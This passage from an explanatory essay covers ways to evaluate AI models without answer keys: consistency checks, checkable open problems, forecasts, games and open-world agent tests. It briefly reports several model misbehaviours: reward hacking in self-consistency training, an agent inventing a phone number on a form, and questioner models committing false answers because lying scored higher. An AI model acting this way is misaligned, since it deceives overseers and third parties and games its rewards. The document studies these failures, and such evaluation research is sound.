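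A trader who could bet at the model's odds would be certain to profit. The trader sells the model two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the client wins and one for 55 cents that pays $1 if the client doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader collects $1.15, pays $1 and keeps 15 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no set of probabilities could fit all the forecasts.

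Andrews and Sarkar measure the contradiction by the guaranteed profit, which here is 15 cents on tickets with a total face value of $2, or 7.5 cents per dollar. They show that the largest guaranteed profit per dollar always equals the distance to the nearest consistent set of forecasts, measured by the largest change to any one forecast. A computer can find the best bets for any group of events whose logical relationships are known.

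Paleka and colleagues also use a guaranteed profit, but their trader bets in a market where errors near 0% and 100% cost more. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the violation is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the paper's threshold for a failure, and the client's 60% and 55% score 0.023. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but they score 0.057. The heavier penalty makes sense because the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite outcome, which is eleven times the 1% forecast for it.

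### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues looked for errors in models whose answers no human could grade. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than people do, so nobody can say whether its evaluation of a difficult position is right. But when a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it can't change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% after Black played that move.

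Such failures were rare, and a deliberate search found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A model that passes random checks may therefore still have serious faults.

The language models of 2023 failed much more often. When GPT-4 forecast the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the two added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases. It strongly violated a rule linking conditional probabilities in 59% of cases. GPT-3.5 decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. For 78 of them, it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the researchers made the criminal record worse. A different model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

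### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

If consistent forecasters also turn out to be accurate, an evaluator could use consistency to rank them today on questions about 2028. Paleka and colleagues tested this with language models from 2024, using questions whose outcomes the researchers already knew but which were decided after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

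Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate. Depending on how the researchers measured contradictions, the correlation between contradictions and the Brier score was 0.62 or 0.85 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 or 0.66 on questions based on news articles. The models' error rates on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

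How closely violations tracked accuracy depended heavily on the rule. With the trading measure, violations of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two question sets. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with fewer violations tended to be less accurate. An evaluator should therefore combine several rules, including some that involve conditional probabilities. The study covered few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because better models do better in general.

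Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship between consistency and accuracy among 15 more recent models, which forecast the next day's returns on 98 stocks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216 and guaranteed profits from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

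### Contradictions in current models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a harder rule. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the court will admit an email, an 80% chance that the client will win if the email is admitted, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The chance of winning must then be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. If the model answers 70% when asked directly, it has contradicted itself.

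Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate contradictions from noise. If the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one is 10, 9 and 11 points across the three wordings, the contradiction is real. If it is 10, −8 and −2, the average is zero, and the firm can remove the noise by averaging several answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but much of Gemini's persisted across wordings, while GLM's was mostly noise.

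GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. All seven models passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to 100%. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words. On these, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average gaps equivalent to about 15 and 19 points for a forecast near 50%. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and when a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more consistent.

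Potash could also calculate the right probabilities, and in every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful to the law firm, which can send the most contradictory answers to the senior lawyer first, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gaps were large, Gemini's direct answers tended to be worse than its calculated ones, while the reverse was true for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

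Context that shouldn't matter can also cause contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most notes significantly increased contradictions in their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, some by about tenfold. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, even though their confidence looked well calibrated.

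### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass tests for contradictions and still be wrong. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules without any knowledge of the events. A model that has learned the wrong notice period for leases may apply it consistently to every version of a question. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, therefore interprets a result with no contradictions as "not refuted", never as "calibrated". Humanity's First Exam avoids this problem because its makers know the right answers.

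A contradiction also doesn't necessarily prove that a model is miscalibrated, because forecasts can be calibrated and still contradict one another. Suppose clients win half their cases. For each case, a model correctly puts the chance of winning at 100% or 0%, but it always puts the chance of not winning at 50%. Both kinds of forecast match the frequencies, so both are calibrated, yet the two chances for each case add up to 150% or 50% instead of 100%. Kato calculates how much miscalibration a set of contradictions proves, which can be none.

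Steady errors, where a model is wrong in the same way every time it is asked a question, are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for them by asking models the same question 15 times. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between tries than smaller models did, but about as many steady ones, or slightly more. A detector that looks for disagreement among a model's answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the steady ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Checking against a second model can help. When Qwen2.5-14B was steadily wrong, Llama-3.1-70B steadily made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time, though today's leading models may share more errors than that.

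Reasoning seems to make a model's errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the share of matching pairs rose from 38% to 51%. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but the results suggest that the remaining mistakes will be harder to find by asking the same question again.

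### Training models to pass the checks

Consistency checks need no labels, so developers could use them to train models as well as test them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty, but warns that a model's beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still terrible.

Rewarding a model only for consistency can teach it to give the same wrong answer every time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After extended training, the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a small Qwen model trained in a similar way. The model worked out the right answers to a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem, then gave "0" as its final answer to both. It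 received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

Milder corrections have had mixed results. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 11% to 3%, but those of the paraphrase rule rose from 13% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

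The trial example shows why such adjustments achieve little. Changing 60% and 55% to 52.5% and 47.5% removes the contradiction but uses no new information about the case. It lowers the total squared error whether or not the client wins, but only by about 2%. If the client wins, the adjusted forecast of a win is less accurate than the original.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train models for consistency, but only alongside an objective based on ground truth, since a model could otherwise become consistent by always answering "0". Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, took this approach with forecasts from GPT-5.1. They trained a smaller model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts together.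 The training penalized contradictions, large changes to the original forecasts and errors on events whose outcomes were known.

On later questions, the revisions reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from weighing the evidence again. Some of the gain may also have come from running the forecaster more times, since averaging ten runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

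Training a model on outcomes alone doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), this training reduced consistency violations by 15% overall but made negation violations 46% worse.

Once a developer has trained a model to follow a rule, following it is weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The correlations that Paleka and colleagues found came from models that, as far as anyone knows, had not been trained this way. Evaluators should therefore keep some rules out of training, as they do with test items. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having a second model search for new checks that the first is likely to fail.

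## Using problems whose answers can be checked afterwards

Checking for contradictions can expose a model's errors, but it can't confirm that the model's answers are right. To do that, an evaluator can set tasks that nobody has completed yet and check the model's answers once the correct ones exist. If the law firm has an appeal pending, it can record the model's prediction today and compare it with the court's ruling next spring. The firm doesn't need the correct answer when it runs the test, and the model can't have memorised a ruling that didn't exist yet.

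The check may come from a proof checker, an expert, a later event, a game score or the result of a real project. These checks cost anywhere from almost nothing to thousands of dollars, and each works only for certain kinds of task.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. No answer key existed, and no person could read through the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms of mathematics. A day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical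 library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

A bug in the kernel could undermine such a check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The Lean community also used two checkers that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the central theorems rest only on the three standard axioms, and that an independent rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes.

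The code could also prove the wrong statement. The kernel doesn't check whether a line named "Riemann hypothesis" means what mathematicians mean by it, so a person has to read the definitions. It helps if someone else wrote the statement beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll did this for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof.

A related mismatch occurred in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. An evaluator therefore couldn't use the Lean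 check to grade the proof in the paper.

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't establish how able Claude is. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks and says Claude pulled far ahead only near the end. One success with an expert's help doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other problems, or on its own.

### Fixing the list of open problems in advance

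To estimate a success rate, an evaluator has to count the failures too. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 it had given them, or roughly 9%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company did not release data on which problems the agents failed to solve, and only 127 of the solutions came with formal code. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI later withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, all from the group without formal code (Lean proofs).

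FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses a list of problems fixed beforehand. Mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, an editorial board judges how notable a solution would be, and programmers write a verifier for each problem, a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, so nobody can find a solution by trying them all.

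According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each leading model gets four attempts at every problem, with coding and web search tools and a budget of a million output tokens (chunks of text) per attempt. Epoch retires a problem once anyone solves it, so the benchmark has no percentage scores.

The benchmark grew to 50 problems in July 2026. The first one AI solved was a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had failed to prove in several attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch later removed that problem because it no longer considered the conjecture notable enough. In August, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited three people and Claude.

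Deciding whether to credit humans or AI with a solution has become difficult. According to the change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch at first counted another problem, in group theory, as solved by humans because the solvers could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and suggested counting these as AI solutions if an analysis needs only two categories. A trend in the number of AI solutions can therefore depend on the labelling policy.

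Failures are also hard to interpret. A verifier can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists, and Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. If a model solved 25 of 50 problems, it would have solved between 56% and 83% of the solvable ones. The verifiers can also be faulty, and Epoch removed two problems in July because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of September. A buyer can make as many attempts as it likes and announce only the successes, so Epoch's own four attempts are better evidence of a success rate.

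*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids most of these difficulties by requiring a Lean proof. A model may prove or disprove each conjecture, so false conjectures are still solvable. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the most interesting ones still open in August 2026. A program checks that each submission proves exactly the trusted statement, adds no axioms and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel. Without these checks, a model could, for example, redefine "prime" to make a conjecture about primes trivial.

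In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Less systematic attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
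| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved two of the problems every time, while its 172 attempts on most of the others all failed. Most of its failures were therefore not due to bad luck, and a few more tries at the same budget would probably have added little.

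Requiring Lean can hide a model's ability, because the model may find a proof but fail to write it in code. A model's proof about one Erdős problem took 18 pages, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. Writing proofs in Lean is becoming easier. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, a task that Anthropic had expected to take years.

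### Questions that nobody has answered online

Most unanswered questions can't be put into Lean. UQ, a benchmark released in 2025, uses 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They range from mathematics and computer science to history and science fiction. Its designers filtered the candidates with fixed rules, had language models judge whether the remaining questions were well defined and difficult, and then had people review them.

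The answers are screened in a similar way. Models check each proposed answer, and only those that pass go to experts, who verify them on a public platform. This depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. The best model at the time of release passed the screening on 75 of the 500 questions (15%), and the first human checks confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

That 15% doesn't measure accuracy, because the screening passes some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. For example, if a model answers 20 of the 500 questions correctly, and the screening passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the experts will receive 16 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Only a quarter of the answers they review will be right, and they will never see the four right answers that the screening rejected. On harder questions, wrong answers outnumber right ones by more, so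 the experts spend more of their time rejecting them. A success is also hard to interpret, since some questions stay unanswered for years only because no expert took an interest.

### Waiting for the event

Forecasts need no expert to grade them, because events supply the answers. The evaluator collects probabilities, waits and calculates the Brier score, which rewards a forecaster for stating the probability it considers correct. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

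p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. Lower scores are better. If the client has a 70% chance of winning an appeal, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a cautious forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a confident forecast of 100%.

Luck in the outcomes makes it hard to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose the firm has many such appeals, each with a 70% chance of success, and one model always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first model's expected score is better by only 0.01. The difference between their scores on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the firm would need roughly 320 independent rulings before the expected difference reached 1.96 standard errors. The rulings might not be independent, because one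 judgment from a higher court might decide dozens of similar cases at once.

Few firms see that many rulings in a year, and by the time the last one arrives, the developer may have replaced the model. Evaluators can shorten the wait with questions that resolve within days, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting a two-year lawsuit. They can also use events from after the model's training ended, as Paleka and colleagues did, provided that the model's search tools can't find the outcome. Until the outcomes are known, the consistency of the forecasts offers a hint of their accuracy.

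### Games with a human comparison

A game provides a score within minutes. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GAMESTORE* that games are suited to measuring general intelligence because people design them to exercise almost every human skill. Developers would soon get to know a fixed set of games, so the researchers built a process for producing new ones.

They began with thousands of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, kept those with good ratings, and had a model select games that could be played in a few minutes and scored with a number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each, and a person played it and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to produce. The first set has 100 games, of which 90 are private.

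The researchers recruited 106 people to play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 played every game three times. Because the models were too slow for live play, the game paused after each second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next moves. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people did.

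The 8.5% is a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down sharply. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, and Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. If a model scored 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65, its geometric mean would be about 8.5% and its ordinary average about 18%. Both are far below the human median. But the human figure for each game comes from only about ten or eleven players, and the models are now old.

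The pauses don't seem to explain the gap, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. Three people rated how much each game required of seven abilities, such as planning and memory. The models had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules, and they came close to the human median mostly on games that made high demands on only one ability. The groups of games compared also differ in other ways, so these results suggest where the models are weak but don't prove it.

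### One long project in the real world

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that give an agent a single project lasting days or weeks, usually with real customers, websites or money. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Afterwards, researchers read the records of what the agent did instead of reducing the run to one score. The aim is to find out what agents can do under favourable conditions, because such abilities may soon become common.

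Their project, CRUX, regularly runs tests of this kind. For the first, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was meant to be easy. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent could also get through the paperwork, including security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review. They did two dry runs, told the agent it was being evaluated and checked its progress every day.

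The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being told to, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

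If the researchers had relied only on Apple's approval, they would have missed two problems. The agent invented a phone number when a form required one, although it had asked for help with the login details. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing. The researchers found the invented number only by reading the records. On bigger projects, the records can be far too long to read in full.

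A single run is weak evidence of reliability. After one success in one attempt, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Repeating the test 100 times would cost about $100,000 and send 100 unwanted apps to Apple's reviewers. Such tests also can't rank models, since two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Other researchers can't reproduce a run exactly, because websites change and a later agent may find an account of the first attempt online. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations and offer the method as a supplement to benchmarks. They publish their records so that others can at least check the analysis.

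Standards also vary between projects. One survey of earlier tests found that almost every one lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a list of human interventions, public records or a proper account of costs. In one experiment, Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. The experiment divided opinion because it did not clearly state what it measured. It was strong evidence that agents can work productively for weeks, but weaker evidence that they produce software of professional quality.

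### Models that examine one another

People may eventually be unable to write questions that are hard enough for the best models. Adversarial psychometrics, a proposal from 2026, has the models write the questions. In each round, one model asks a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Each of the other models gives a probability that the answer is yes and receives a Brier score once the answer is revealed. The questioner scores higher the further apart the other models' probabilities are.

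If five models answer 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%, the variance is about 0.15, and the questioner scores well. A question about a secret, such as whether the questioner is thinking of an even number, should earn nothing, because sensible models will all say 50%. To score well, a questioner has to find questions that only some of the other models can answer.

The questioner's committed answer counts as correct even when it is false, so no outside judge settles disputes. In a first trial with 11 models, some questions were about the output of a short program, so the researchers could run the program and see which questioners had lied. The committed answer was true 87% of the time, but false answers earned the questioner 2.4 times as much as true ones. GPT-5.5 came first overall and was also the least honest questioner. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and placed lower than expected.

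This changes what the game measures, because a model that knows the right answer is yes, and also knows that 13% of commitments are false, should say 87% instead of 100%. Several models learned to predict what the questioner had committed to instead of answering the question. For example, one model had repeatedly asked whether the year was 2025 and always committed to yes, so another forecast yes even though the year was 2026. The designers regard such insight into other players as part of intelligence, but a law firm has little use for it.

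The designers point out that the scores correlate at 0.94 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. But the 11 models ranged from the old GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any sensible test would rank models that far apart in a similar order. Those benchmarks also have answer keys, so the agreement doesn't show that the method would work on questions beyond human knowledge. Rewarding questioners only for true commitments would discourage lying, but it would require the outside judge that the method was meant to avoid.

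### The work that nobody can check

These methods work only on tasks whose answers can be checked afterwards, and those tasks are not a random sample of useful work. Epoch AI acknowledges that its open problems favour questions that ask for a specific object or algorithm, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at these. The AI GameStore leaves out games that take hours or have no numerical score. Courts rule only on disputes that the parties don't settle.

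Suppose the firm can eventually check a fifth of its work, and a model gets 95% of that right. If the firm knows nothing about the other four-fifths, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Checking more tasks of the checkable kind would make the 95% estimate more precise but would barely narrow that range.

There is also a reason to expect models to do worse on problems whose answers can't be checked. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough for developers to train on. A proof checker that grades a model's answer can also reward the model millions of times during training, but nobody can automate rewards in this way for advice on an undecided point of law. METR's finding that agents did substantially worse when people assessed their work as a whole fits this explanation. Failure on checkable tasks may therefore be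 easier to extrapolate than success, because a model that does badly on the tasks that are easiest to train for is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

Still, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that models' abilities aren't limited to problems people have already solved. Lean has also greatly widened the range of mathematics that evaluators can check, from specific objects to general theorems. No comparable tool exists for legal advice, so the firm would have to test directly whether models that forecast rulings well also write good memos. It could rank ten models by their forecasts and have the senior lawyer rank the same ten by their memos. If the two rankings are similar, the forecasts are some guide to the quality of the memos, at least for memos the lawyer can judge.
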